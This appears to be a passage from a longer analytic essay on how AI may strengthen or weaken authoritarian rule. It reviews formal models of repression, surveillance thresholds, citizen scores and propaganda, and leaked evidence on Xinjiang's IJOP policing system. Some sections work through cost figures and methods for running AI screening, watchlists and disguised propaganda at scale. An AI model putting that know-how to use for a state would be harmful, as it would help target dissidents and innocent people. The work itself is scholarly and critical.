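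In the game, a government chooses how much effort to put into prevention, and an opposition group chooses how much to put into organising. They choose at the same time because neither can clearly see what the other is doing. If prevention works, the government stays in power. If it fails, the opposition can try to take power, and the more effort it has put into organising, the more likely it is to succeed. The government gets a payoff of 1 if it survives, the opposition gets 1 if it doesn't, and both have a penalty for their own effort subtracted.

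Better technology makes effort cheaper for both sides. Mobile phones, for example, help protesters coordinate and also help the police find them.

Dragu and Lupu work through a simple version. Let *r* be the probability that prevention works, *p* the probability that an opposition which escapes prevention then brings the government down, and *t* the level of technology. The government falls with probability (1 − *r*)*p*. Effort costs the government *r*²/2*t* and the opposition *p*²/2*t*, so each extra bit of effort costs more than the last, and all of it gets cheaper as *t* rises. Each side's best choice, given what it expects from the other, is then:

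- Government: *r* = *tp*
- Opposition: *p* = *t*(1 − *r*)

A government that expects a more active opposition represses more, whereas an opposition that expects more repression organises less. Solving the two equations together gives *r* = *t*²/(1 + *t*²) and *p* = *t*/(1 + *t*²), which produce these results:

| Technology (*t*) | Prevention works (*r*) | Opposition wins if it escapes (*p*) | Government falls |
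|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 5 | 96% | 19% | 0.7% |

Technology at first makes the government less secure. The danger to the government peaks when *t* is about 0.58 and then declines, so people who thought the internet would topple dictators and people who thought it would entrench them could both be right, at different times. Dragu and Lupu say the opposition begins to reduce its effort after this peak, but by their formula its effort increases until *t* reaches 1. Between 0.58 and 1, the opposition tries harder but becomes less likely to win because prevention is improving faster.

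The shape of this curve depends on the specific formulas. Without assuming those formulas, Dragu and Lupu can still prove that better technology leads to more preventive repression and a greater chance of stifling the opposition early, but the overall chance that the government falls could increase or decrease.

The model also covers technology that helps only one side. If it helps only the opposition, as a new messaging app might, the government responds with more repression but still ends up worse off, so it would ban the app if it could. If it helps only the government, as facial recognition might, the government becomes steadily safer. A government therefore benefits from being able to choose which technologies to allow. AI surveillance looks closest to the facial recognition case, although protesters can also use language models to write, translate and plan.

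A country without protests or mass killings may still be badly repressed. Governments tend to commit mass killings after people have started to resist, so these killings are less likely if nobody manages to organise. Studies that look only at established protest movements would also miss any movement like Poland's Solidarity that repression prevented from starting.

The model has no unit for *t*, so nobody can place China or any other country in the table. It also leaves out disobedience and error, which both matter for the AI scenario. Dragu and Lupu count the expense of paying and controlling the people who carry out repression, but they assume that technology makes repression as a whole cheaper. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that even a government with excellent surveillance depends on enforcers who can shirk, defect or disobey. The government in the model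 also never arrests the wrong person, and repression never turns a loyal citizen into an opponent.

### The calibration dilemma

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) is about errors in predicting who is dangerous. Any system that makes such predictions gives people a risk score, and somebody has to choose the decision threshold, the score above which the system flags a person. (This is unrelated to the thresholds in Kuran's model.) A lower threshold catches more real opponents but also flags more harmless people, a tradeoff that Anastasopoulos and Lian call "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

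The numbers are worse than most people would guess. Take a country of 10 million with 1,000 people who are really organising against the government:

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers it catches | 99% | 70% |
| Innocent people it flags | 1% | 0.01% |
| Organisers caught | 990 | 700 |
| Organisers missed | 10 | 300 |
| Innocent people flagged | 99,990 | About 1,000 |
| Share of flagged people who are organisers | 1% | 41% |

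Although the loose setting catches 99 percent of organisers and wrongly flags only 1 percent of innocent people, 99 percent of the people it flags are innocent, because organisers are so rare. It flags 99,990 of the 9,999,000 innocent people and 990 of the 1,000 organisers. About 41 percent of the people flagged by the strict setting are organisers, but it misses 300 others, which could be enough to start Kuran's cascade.

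Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no update, extra data or better engineering will remove the dilemma, and any imperfect system does have to trade one error against the other. But a better system can reduce both. One that caught 95 percent of organisers and wrongly flagged 0.001 percent of everyone else would find 950 organisers and about 100 innocent people, and few dictators would worry about that many mistakes. How serious the dilemma is therefore depends largely on whether such accuracy is possible. Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt it because real threats are rare, people change their behaviour once they know they are being watched, and officials manipulate the figures.

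### Zero-Covid and the White Paper protests

China is Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example. Since March 2022 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has required large platforms to register recommendation algorithms that could affect "public opinion" or "social mobilization". Companies must file key details and a self-assessment, and update them when the system changes. The regulator published the first batch of filings that August, including those from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Later rules for synthetic media and generative AI added identity checks and human review of politically sensitive functions. Anastasopoulos and Lian interpret these developments as a constant argument within the government about how much error it can tolerate.

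The registry shows that Beijing cares about the settings of AI systems. It is weaker evidence about the calibration dilemma, because it covers systems that decide which posts and videos people see, not systems the police might use to pick out likely protesters. The filings don't show how the police configure such a system.

In the political part of their account, Beijing judges local officials on how stable their areas are, which gives them good reason to crack down too broadly and to make the statistics look better than they are. Citizens respond with masks, coded language and private chats. If the crackdown causes a public outcry, Beijing loosens the controls and repairs the damage with propaganda, until the next sensitive moment. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle "threshold whiplash".

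Their example is the end of zero-Covid, a policy of strict lockdowns that local officials enforced for nearly three years. In November 2022, protests against it broke out across China. They became known as the White Paper protests because demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper. Everyone knew what the paper meant, but it had no forbidden words for a censor to find. On 7 December, with the economy also under strain, Beijing announced the most sweeping relaxation of the rules so far.

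The protests are good evidence that controls on everyone can unite people who would otherwise have little in common. They also fit Kuran's model, since holding up a blank sheet is a low-risk way to find out how many others feel the same. They are harder to explain as the result of a badly chosen decision threshold, because the lockdowns confined whole neighbourhoods as a matter of policy, and most of the people inside had not been mistaken for dissidents. Beijing ended the lockdowns by relaxing its health rules, not by deciding to tolerate more dissidents. The Communist Party is still in power, although Kuran's theory suggests that a sudden retreat is dangerous.

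A second case has a similar problem. In *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, an interview with Gultasli, Anastasopoulos describes how people who wanted to protest over a banking scandal in Henan province were falsely marked as Covid-positive to keep them away. He counts this as a false positive that produced public outrage. But somebody marked those people on purpose, so the outrage came from deliberate abuse of a system that worked as its operators wanted. If anything, the case suggests that a digital control system can be dangerous to a regime even when its predictions are perfect.

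### How much error can a ruler afford?

A government could try to escape the dilemma by screening in two stages, first using the loose setting and then having a stronger language model reread a month of messages from each of the 100,980 people flagged. At 20,000 tokens per person per day and $8 per million tokens, the price of the leading models, the second stage would cost $4.80 a person, or about $485,000 in total. If the second model kept 95 percent of the organisers and 1 percent of the innocent people, the final list would have about 940 organisers and 1,000 innocents. The strict setting found only 700 organisers for the same number of innocents.

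The 1 percent figure is optimistic because it assumes that the second model makes different mistakes from the first. Both models read the same messages, so if the first wrongly flags a man for his violent jokes, the second may well do the same. If the second model cleared only 70 percent of the innocent people, 30,000 of them would still be on the list. Checking a different kind of evidence, such as who met whom, would probably help more than having a second model read the same text. Rereading messages also cannot identify an organiser who never writes anything down.

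A ruler may also decide to accept the false positives. In his interview with Gultasli, Anastasopoulos warns that people wrongly labelled as threats may become real ones. Compared with the strict setting, the loose one catches 290 more organisers and flags 98,990 more innocent people, or about 341 for each extra organiser. If fewer than one in 341 of these people became an organiser as a result, the ruler would still face fewer uncaught organisers than under the strict setting.

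Sending 100,000 innocent people to prison could easily produce more opponents than that, especially among their families. Putting them on a watchlist they never find out about would produce almost none. The calibration dilemma is therefore much worse for arrests than for mild or secret measures, and a regime can use the loose setting to decide whom to watch and the strict one to decide whom to arrest. It still has to watch 100,000 people, but language models have made that cheap.

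Surveillance can deter people even if it predicts their behavior poorly, as with Orwell's telescreen. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the modern equivalent the "panopticon bluff", after an eighteenth-century prison design in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them. In the University of Georgia's summary of their work, *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, Anastasopoulos says that much of AI's power for authoritarian leaders comes from the perception that it sees everything.

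He also argues that false positives undermine deterrence, because people obey in the belief that they will then be left alone. The figures in the table give this only limited support. Under the loose setting, an organiser has a 99 percent chance of trouble and everyone else has a 1 percent chance, so people still have a strong reason not to organise. If the state repeated the exercise every month and made new mistakes each time, an innocent person's chance of trouble would be 11 percent over a year and 70 percent over ten years, and obedience would start to look pointless. In practice, the system would probably flag many of the same people repeatedly, which would harm them but leave everyone else more confident that obedience protects them.

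The University of Georgia summary suggests that people become less afraid once they understand the limits of surveillance. This may be true of a whole population, but each person who wants to test those limits has to take the risk alone, which is the same problem Kuran describes. A government's bluff about its surveillance can therefore last a long time if the first few people who test it go to prison.

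### The ruler's information problem

In the models so far, the ruler knows whether he is popular. In late 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd in Bucharest that party officials had assembled, and was visibly shocked when people jeered. He and his wife were dead within four days. The political economist Ronald Wintrobe called this kind of predicament the "dictator's dilemma": the more people fear a ruler, the less he learns about what they think, and the more reason he has to feel insecure.

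Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, modelled this as a game to test whether it holds. A ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both see the same public sign, such as the mood of a crowd. A popular ruler always gets praise, but an unpopular one sometimes does too, and more often the more repressive his regime is. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces, which is costly but guarantees his survival, and the opposition decides whether to challenge him. An unpopular ruler who hasn't mobilised loses power if the opposition challenges him.

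Suppose that both sides start out thinking there is a 40 percent chance that the ruler is popular, and that the opposition will challenge an unprepared ruler only if it thinks the chance that he is unpopular is above 40 percent. After the crowd has cheered, three regimes with different levels of repression face these situations:

| Chance that an unpopular ruler hears praise | Cost of mobilising (staying in power is worth 1) | Chance that this ruler is popular | What happens |
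|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | 77% | The opposition believes the praise and stays at home |
| 70% | 0.6 | 49% | The ruler gambles that the praise is real, and the opposition challenges him |
| 95% | 0.1 | 41% | The ruler mobilises, perhaps for no reason |

The middle ruler is in Ceaușescu's position. Mobilising would leave him with a payoff of 0.4, so he prefers to take a 49 percent chance of survival without it. The harshest ruler knows even less about his popularity, but using his security forces reduces his payoff so little that he cracks down without knowing whether he needs to, and he survives.

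This weakens the hope that ignorance will bring down an AI-equipped dictatorship. If AI makes repression easier, it moves a regime towards the bottom row. However, Gehlbach and colleagues assume that mobilisation always works, whereas the Tsar's troops in Petrograd joined the crowd.

These models also cover only whether the ruler survives, and a badly informed ruler can do enormous damage without losing power. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper from the University of Chicago, presents a model in which this problem gets worse over time. Repression makes the consequences of losing office worse for the dictator, so he chooses advisers for loyalty over competence, and they are more likely to let him make a serious mistake.

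### What AI learns from frightened people

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued that AI could solve the problem by letting a dictatorship collect everything its citizens say and do and work out what they want. He thinks that concentrating information in one place, which was a handicap for such regimes in the twentieth century, may become an advantage. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) disagree in *Spirals of Delusion*, and Farrell (2023) restates their case more bluntly in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*. He argues that officials whose careers depend on a statistic will falsify it, and that an AI system that learns from false statistics will reproduce them. Democracies have the same trouble with biased algorithms, but critics there can at least complain in public. Farrell admits that the original article made a plausible case without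 testing it.

The political scientist Eddie Yang did test part of it. As Farrell describes the study, Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and scored them with a real political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. He found that self-censorship makes censors' tools less effective, because people who have lived with censorship for decades avoid dangerous language and the system gets few examples of it. Adding more of the same data barely helped. According to the paper's abstract, posted on the blog Marginal Revolution in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), accuracy falls as repression increases, and falls further in a crisis, when the government most needs accuracy.

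Data from Chinese speakers on Twitter, who could write more freely, did help. So censors at home can learn from free speech abroad. This matters in the long run because a totalitarian world government would have no uncensored country left to learn from.

Modern language models have probably weakened Yang's result. He studied systems that learn to censor from labelled posts, whereas today's models have been trained on a vast amount of uncensored text from all over the world and don't need Weibo posts to learn how angry citizens write. Yang's *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* maintains that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the problem. That claim is more convincing if the problem is finding out what people really think. A model can recognise a forbidden opinion in a message, but if the message contains only praise, a better model will just classify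 it as praise with greater confidence.

People also invent new codes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how WeChat, Weibo and Douyin use AI to scan text, photos and videos in real time and block sensitive material before it spreads, but argues that the same shortage of honest data limits how well such systems detect dissent. A language model can probably learn a new code quickly once people use it widely, but the protesters who held up blank sheets of paper in 2022 needed their code to work for only a few days.

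A commenter on Farrell's essay raised a more basic objection, that the Chinese Communist Party may not need especially good data because it has ruled since 1949 with patchy reports from local officials and informants. The table above also suggests this, at least for regimes that are able to repress people they know little about.

### Would reading private messages help?

Weibo posts are public, and a government that could also read private messages and listen to conversations at home might learn a great deal more. Kuran reports that before the Iranian revolution, some senior bureaucrats criticised the Shah's extravagance, but only in front of family and close friends, where a microphone in the home would have picked it up.

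It would also have avoided one half of the information problem. Anastasopoulos says in the interview with Gultasli that regional officials in China play down signs of unrest because they want to report stability to Beijing. If messages went straight to a central system, those officials couldn't tone them down first. This could be AI's most useful contribution for a ruler who mainly worries about subordinates lying to him.

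The other half is harder to avoid, because it depends on what people believe about their privacy. If they think their messages are private, they will be honest and the state will learn who dislikes it, but the surveillance won't frighten them. Once they know or suspect that the state is reading, they will be frightened and stop being honest. A regime will struggle to get candour from a channel and use it to intimidate people for long, because every arrest based on a private message warns everyone else. The Allies had a similar problem in the Second World War, when acting too often on decoded German messages could have revealed that they had broken the codes.

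Gehlbach and colleagues assume that people in a repressive country censor themselves even with old acquaintances, which is the pessimistic view from the ruler's standpoint. That seems too strong as a general rule, since the Iranian bureaucrats did talk to their friends, and hardly anyone can hide their views at home every day for years. The assumption is more realistic if everyone knows there are microphones in the walls.

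A state could get around the trade-off by making examples of people for what they say in public and secretly using private messages only to measure opinion. It could also invent a different explanation for each arrest, or punish only some kinds of speech. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach and Luo, 2022), which uses an earlier version of the model, shows that the dilemma disappears if the ruler can adjust punishment to produce exactly as much self-censorship as he wants. Dragu and Lupu think China already does something like this. It lets people complain about some policies, so the government learns what is wrong, but censors posts that might bring people together to act. A language model that can distinguish a complaint about hospital queues from a plan to march on the hospital would make such a policy much easier to run. But citizens have to believe that complaining is safe,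 and a nervous local official can destroy that belief by arresting a few complainers.

The state could also watch what people do, since behaviour is harder to fake than opinions. For example, it could look for people who leave their phones at home before a meeting or suddenly stop messaging an old friend. But many innocent people do these things too, so the state would again get false positives. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (2026), from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), notes that digital control has not given even China full control of what people do offline, and that the party still relies on neighbourhood committees, local cadres and community police stations.

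If a regime managed to measure what its people really thought, the results would help it only as long as they didn't leak. In Kuran's model, people hold back because they don't know how many others agree with them, so proof that a large share of the population secretly opposes the government could be enough to start a revolution.

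## Mathematical models of citizen scores and state propaganda

A government that finds 100,000 people complaining about it has alternatives to arresting them. It could publish low scores for them and leave their neighbours and employers to react, or try to persuade them that they have little to complain about. Economists have modelled both approaches, and in their models each works only if people have some reason to trust what the government tells them.

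### How one score recruits the neighbours

In *Digital Dystopia* (2021), the economist Jean Tirole models how a government could suppress dissent with little more than a public score. He calls the paper an exercise in "(social) science fiction" and doesn't claim that any government has managed this.

Each person in the model chooses whether to be honest and whether to obey the government politically. Honesty here means behaving decently towards others, for example by paying debts and not cheating customers. The government observes both choices. Everyone wants to look honest. Other people care whether someone is honest, because they may have to deal with that person, but they don't care about the person's politics.

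If the government publishes separate records of people's honesty and politics, employers and neighbours read only the one about honesty, so dissenters lose nothing socially. The government therefore publishes a single score, which is high only if a person is both honest and obedient. A stranger who sees a low score can't tell whether it belongs to a cheat or a dissenter, so the stranger will be wary of both and punish dissent without meaning to help the government.

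Here is a simplified illustration with invented numbers. Dissent is worth 5 to someone, and the official penalty for it is 2:

- With separate records, dissent costs 2, so the person dissents.
- With a combined score, dissent also makes others suspect dishonesty, which costs the person 4. The total is 6, so the person obeys.

The police are no harsher than before. But the 4 isn't fixed, because it depends on who else has a low score. Suppose a low score makes this person lose 4 when everyone assumes that low scorers are cheats. If half of them are known to be decent people who merely dissented, the loss should be only about 2, and the person will dissent after all. The score deters this person only while more than three-quarters of low scorers are cheats. Each new dissenter makes a low score slightly weaker evidence of cheating, which makes it easier for others to dissent, a bit like the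 growing crowd in Kuran's model of protests.

Tirole's full model calculates the stigma instead of assuming it. Each person has a hidden degree of concern for others, *v*, between 0 and 1. Honest behaviour costs *c* and does *e* worth of good to other people, which the person values at *ve*. Strangers estimate *v* from the score, and *g* is the gap between their estimates for people with good and bad scores. The person values reputation at *r* per point and dislikes obeying by an amount *d*. People then behave honestly if:

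- Separate records: *ve* − *c* + *rg* ≥ 0
- Combined score: *ve* − *c* + *rg* ≥ *d*

Take *c* = *e* = *r* = 1, with *v* spread evenly across the population and *d* = 0.2 for ordinary people. The model gives these results:

| | Honest | Obedient |
|---|---|---|
| Separate records | 50% | 0% |
| Combined score | 30% | 30% |
| Combined score, if half the population would never obey | 12% | 12% |

The combined score makes 30 percent of people obey, but 20 percent stop being honest because a good score now requires too much of them. In the last row, the committed dissenters make a low score less shameful, so only 23 percent of everyone else obeys. Tirole concludes that a government would accept the loss of honesty only if it cared enough about obedience, and that the method suits a population that is already fairly docile.

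The score might still be popular. Without a public record, nobody in this example would have a reason to be honest with strangers, so the government could truthfully say that its score had raised honesty from zero to 30 percent.

### When a combined score fails

Close-knit communities are hard to control this way. Friends, relatives and fellow villagers already know whether someone pays their debts, so they learn nothing new about that person's honesty from a low score. The method works best on people who mostly deal with strangers, as in large cities and on online platforms. Tirole notes that China's Uyghurs form a close-knit society and also find compliance unusually burdensome, so under his model, soft control is unlikely to work well on them.

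The government also has to keep out competitors. A private company with the same data would leave politics out of its ratings, because its customers want to know who is reliable. People would then use the private rating and ignore the official one.

A citizen score also works only if the government restrains itself. If officials punish honest critics with low scores, the score stops being a guide to honesty and strangers stop consulting it. Tirole therefore thinks the government must publish its formula and stick to it, while hiding the separate components of each person's score. That would be hard for a regime whose officials have few checks on their power, and harder still if a language model scored people's loyalty by a method nobody could explain.

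Businesses use the same technique, though they have no police. Booking.com's default ranking takes into account whether a hotel pays its commission on time, which matters much more to Booking.com than to travellers. Hotels pay promptly because travellers might otherwise never see their listings.

### Scores that depend on friends

Tirole then lets the score include a person's friends, as in the Extra Credits video about Sesame Credit. Anyone who associates with a dissenter gets a low score too. People divide into three groups:

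- Model citizens are honest and obedient, and avoid dissenters to protect their good scores.
- Compliers obey but aren't honest. They have low scores anyway, and obey only so that model citizens will still associate with them.
- Dissenters do neither, and lose the company of model citizens.

A complier obeys if the company of model citizens is worth more to them than dissent. Suppose that company would be worth 10 if everyone were a model citizen, and proportionally less if fewer people were. A complier who values dissent at 5 will then obey once more than half the population are model citizens.

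This makes the rule powerful but unpredictable. Tirole shows that, if social contact matters enough, the same country could end up with everyone obeying or everyone dissenting, because in either case a person who broke with the majority would have nobody to talk to. The video considered only the outcome in which everyone obeys. A ruler who adds friendships to the score could end up with less obedience than he would get from a simple combined score.

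Close friendships offer some protection, since people who care only about their close friends' opinions will ignore the score. But most people also need strangers to trust them, and Tirole finds that citizens in his model may then drop even a close friend. He compares this to East Germany, where people cut valuable ties because of the Stasi. Facial recognition and AI have since made it much cheaper to map who knows whom.

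### Persuading people who expect propaganda

A citizen score changes people's behaviour without changing their opinion of the government. Propaganda is meant to change opinions, but it is unclear why people would believe a government that obviously wants praise.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models how to persuade people who are Bayesian, meaning that they update their beliefs correctly according to the rules of probability. In its standard example, a judge thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a defendant is guilty and will convict if the chance reaches 50 percent. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but must report the result truthfully.

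The same arithmetic works for a government. Suppose citizens think there is a 30 percent chance that their government is competent, and will support it if the chance is at least 50 percent. The government sets up a news agency that always praises a competent government and praises an incompetent one three times out of seven. Among 100 such governments:

- 30 are competent, and the agency praises all of them.
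- 70 are incompetent, and the agency praises 30 and criticises 40.

Someone who hears praise knows that 30 of the 60 praised governments are competent. That 50 percent chance is just enough to earn support, so the government wins support 60 percent of the time. It would win support 30 percent of the time with completely honest news and never with no news. These are percentages of occasions, not of citizens, because all citizens in the example think alike.

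Nobody in this example is fooled, and average opinion hasn't improved. Citizens' belief is 50 percent after praise and 0 percent after criticism, which still averages 30 percent when weighted by how often each occurs. The government gains because its news never raises belief more than necessary to win support. Its highest possible chance of support is the starting belief divided by the belief it needs, which is 30/50, or 60 percent.

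The example assumes that the government chooses its rule in advance and can't break it. It also assumes that citizens know the rule and have no other news, and that the government knows what they initially believe. Real dictatorships are unlikely to meet all of these conditions.

The first is the most doubtful, since a dictator can simply tell the editor what to print. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a source that is sometimes independent and sometimes under the leader's control, and the audience doesn't know which. With the numbers above, suppose the agency is honest whenever it is free, but the government dictates its reports more than 43 percent of the time. More than 30 of the 70 incompetent governments then get praise, so praise no longer raises belief to 50 percent, and support falls from 60 percent of the time to zero. The drop would be more gradual in a real population,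 where people need different amounts of convincing, but a government can still ruin its own propaganda by controlling it too tightly.

Other news also limits what propaganda can do, as Gehlbach, Vorobyev and Shirikov point out in *A Model of Censorship and Propaganda*. If leaked reports reduce the starting belief to 10 percent, the government's best chance of support falls to 20 percent. The government could censor the leaks, but it also relies on outside information. *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* finds that a government will limit its censorship so that it can tell when to invest in repression, and that its propaganda will end up giving citizens no information.

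Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, considers a prosecutor who doesn't know how likely guilt was initially. A dictator surrounded by flattery has a similar problem. If he thinks the starting belief is 30 percent when it is 20, the rule above raises belief only to 37 percent and never wins support. A more honest agency could have won support 40 percent of the time. AI that reads private messages could help him avoid this mistake.

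Fear of punishment makes propaganda more effective. Suppose that harsher punishment for protesters makes citizens willing to support the government if they see a 40 percent chance that it is competent. The highest probability of support that propaganda can achieve then rises from 60 to 75 percent. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a model from the University of Chicago, repression and propaganda also strengthen each other, partly because removing the most sceptical citizens leaves a population that is easier to persuade. This supports the argument in *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2024) that researchers should study censorship, propaganda, surveillance and repression as a single system.

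### Rulers who survive by seeming competent

*How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) explains why people believe propaganda without assuming that the ruler keeps to a rule. In its model, a ruler is either competent or incompetent. A small informed elite knows which, but the public has to guess from its own living standards, state propaganda and what the elite says in independent media. If the public decides that the ruler is incompetent, it overthrows him.

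Propaganda can persuade people because a competent ruler can show real achievements for free, while an incompetent one has to pay to fake them. Suppose half of all rulers are competent, and half of the incompetent ones pay for convincing fakes. Out of 100 rulers, 75 then look successful, and 50 of those are competent. The public is therefore right to raise its estimate that a successful-looking ruler is competent from 50 to 67 percent, even though a third of such rulers are faking their achievements.

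An incompetent ruler also has to keep the elite quiet, by bribing it or by censoring its media. Money spent on fakes, bribes, censors and police can't be used to raise living standards, which people can see for themselves. These methods can get him through a mild recession but perhaps not a severe one. When both bribery and censorship could work, bribery gives him a better chance of staying in power. For example, the intelligence chief of Peru's president Alberto Fujimori paid television stations million-dollar bribes to slant their coverage.

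Dictators in this model use violence only as a last resort, because it suggests that everything else has failed. A later article, *Informational Autocrats* (2018), reports that among dictators who lasted at least five years, 58 percent of those who took office in the 1980s killed more than ten people a year for political reasons, compared with 28 percent of those who took office in the 2000s. This decline fits the theory, but Guriev and Treisman acknowledge that foreign pressure and the end of the Cold War could also have reduced the killing.

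In *A theory of informational autocracy* (2020), informational autocrats replace openly violent ones once the informed elite is large enough, and give way to democracy when the elite becomes too large to bribe or censor. AI could raise that limit by making a large elite much cheaper to censor.

A ruler who starts out this way can turn to open repression. Guriev and Treisman's own examples include Turkey, which detained tens of thousands of people after an attempted coup in 2016, and Vladimir Putin's Russia, which has since jailed many critics of the war in Ukraine.

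### Crude propaganda as a show of strength

Some propaganda is so clumsy that it can hardly be meant to persuade. China's main television news programme, *Xinwen Lianbo*, airs nationwide every evening at seven, and many viewers dislike or ridicule it. The political scientist Haifeng Huang argues in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018) that it displays the government's power. If a government can put a boring programme on screens across the country every night, it can probably also deal with protesters.

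Suppose deterring protest is worth 5 to any government, and a national propaganda campaign costs a strong government 2 and a weak one 8. Only the strong government gains from running a campaign, so viewers can correctly infer its strength from the campaign even if they believe none of the content.

Huang tested this on 598 Chinese internet users and found that crude propaganda worsened their opinion of the government but also made them less willing to protest. Such propaganda might protect a regime in the short term while making more people want it gone. The deterrent effect also depends on the message. *Twisted Tongue*, a study of Chinese propaganda during Covid, found that crude messages in favour of reopening were less effective at deterring protest because they strengthened the belief that protesters had been right.

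*A Theory of Autocratic Propaganda* (Carter and Carter, 2023) combines the two ideas in one model, in which citizens are unsure how well the regime performs and how harshly it could repress them. The ruler has to choose to some extent between impressing citizens and frightening them, since a boast that everyone recognises as false may be frightening but won't make him look competent.

### What cheap, personalised messages change

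AI makes propaganda cheaper, which doesn't always help the propagandist. If every incompetent ruler could afford convincing fakes, all 100 rulers in the earlier example would look successful, so looking successful would leave the public's belief at 50 percent. If a campaign cost the weak government 1 instead of 8, that government would run one too, and viewers could no longer infer strength from it. A large number of AI-written posts is therefore weak evidence of a government's power. Forcing every television station to carry the same programme is still difficult, so doing that may remain a more effective threat.

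Personalised messages have a clearer advantage. Go back to citizens who see a 30 percent chance that the government is competent, but suppose that half are loyal and need only 40 percent to support it, while the other half are sceptical and need 60 percent:

| | Loyal half | Sceptical half | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same news for everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tailored news | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |
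| Tailored news, but people can choose which version to read | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The state can feed the loyal half more flattering news because they need less convincing. But the sceptics' version is more honest and therefore more useful, so loyal citizens will read it instead if they can choose. *The Dictator's Dilemma* likewise concludes that individual messages work no better for the dictator than public ones when citizens choose their own sources. The personal AI agent Amodei describes, which shapes someone's opinions over many years, would therefore be much more dangerous if the state banned every alternative. Real people don't calculate probabilities the way citizens in these models do, so experiments are needed to measure how well AI messages persuade them.

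A government could also disguise its messages as the work of ordinary citizens, since people discount sources they know it controls. Language models make these fake citizens cheap to produce, but the 43 percent limit applies to them too. Once people suspect that the government controls too many apparently independent voices, they will stop believing any of them, including the government's real supporters.

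In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) asks what rulers would do if changing public opinion became cheaper. In his model, a ruling elite needs a majority for each policy but doesn't know which policy it will want next. Changing a few people's opinions costs little, but the cost rises disproportionately as the number of people grows.

Suppose that getting its policy adopted is worth 10 to the elite, and that moving a share *x* of the public costs 100*x*². If 80 percent oppose the policy, winning over 30 percent of the public costs 9. If 60 percent oppose it, winning over 10 percent costs only 1. An elite that may change its mind would therefore prefer a roughly even split, so that it can cheaply win a majority for or against a policy. Kunievsky calls this a "polarization pull", and shows that cheaper persuasion speeds it up. By polarisation he means an even split of opinion, which doesn't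 require hostility between the two sides.

If a second elite takes turns in power with the first, the first may instead want a majority too large for its rival to afford to overturn. At the price above, the rival would give up if more than about 82 percent of the public opposed it. If AI made persuasion four times cheaper, overturning even a unanimous public would cost only 6.25, so no majority would be safe. In Kunievsky's simulations, both elites then push opinion towards an even split.

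The model does not test whether AI can make persuasion that cheap. It also assumes that a ruler needs majority support for each policy, so it fits a democracy, or a regime that still has to win votes, better than a totalitarian state. A dictator might like the public to be evenly divided over tax policy, but in Kuran's model, open division over whether he should stay in power would be very dangerous for him.

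## Leaked files and technical investigations of surveillance in autocracies

The most detailed evidence of how a real government combines mass surveillance with policing comes from Xinjiang, a region in north-western China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. From 2017 the authorities held perhaps a million of them in camps, which the government calls vocational training centres. Officials used a computer system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), to help pick many of the detainees. Outsiders know about it from a copy of the police app, several leaks and one large hack. This material came from different offices by different routes and is mostly consistent.

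### The app that officers carried

Officials in Xinjiang used a phone app to communicate with the platform. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018, asked Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it, and described the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). A copyright notice and a digital certificate linked the app to a company that then belonged to CETC, a state-owned military contractor, and someone familiar with the app recognised the screenshots. The investigators had no password and never connected to the police servers, so they could see what the app required officials to do, but learned much less about how the central system chose its targets.

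Officers used the app to enter personal details, including blood type and height to the centimetre, and to report anything suspicious. The central system also sent them "investigative missions". One menu listed 36 types of people for special attention, such as those who seldom used their front door, had given up their smartphones, or had collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Officers also had to look for 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp.

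The technology was cruder than the government's talk of precise, predictive policing suggests. Much of it seems to have run on if-then rules. Under one rule, for example, officers were to investigate anyone driving a car registered to someone else. The app used facial recognition to compare faces with ID photos, but Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the central system used anything more advanced to analyse its data. Most of the known rules were simple, but applying them to the phones, cars and electricity meters of a whole region required a computer system.

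### From four phone calls to a camp

Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) follows one detainee, whom it calls Ms. T. She appears in a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. An anonymous source in Xinjiang gave the spreadsheet to Radio Free Asia. To check the list, Human Rights Watch showed it to Uyghurs abroad, who found 18 members of their immediate families on it. It also compared nearly 200 ID numbers with an official court blacklist and found two matches. When it called a foreign phone number in Ms. T's entry, her sister answered.

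Her case went through these steps:

1. Data: the system recorded four calls to Ms. T from her sister's number in March 2017, with their length in seconds.
2. Flag: it marked her for "links to sensitive countries".
3. Questioning: police interrogated her and asked specifically about the sister who lived abroad.
4. Detention: officials sent her to a camp. Neither courts nor prosecutors seem to have had any part in such decisions.

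Her sister later heard that Ms. T was working in a factory and could go home only at weekends. The list records no home visit for her, although visits were a normal part of the process. The app would send an official to someone's door with a set of questions, and the official would note whether the person seemed suspicious.

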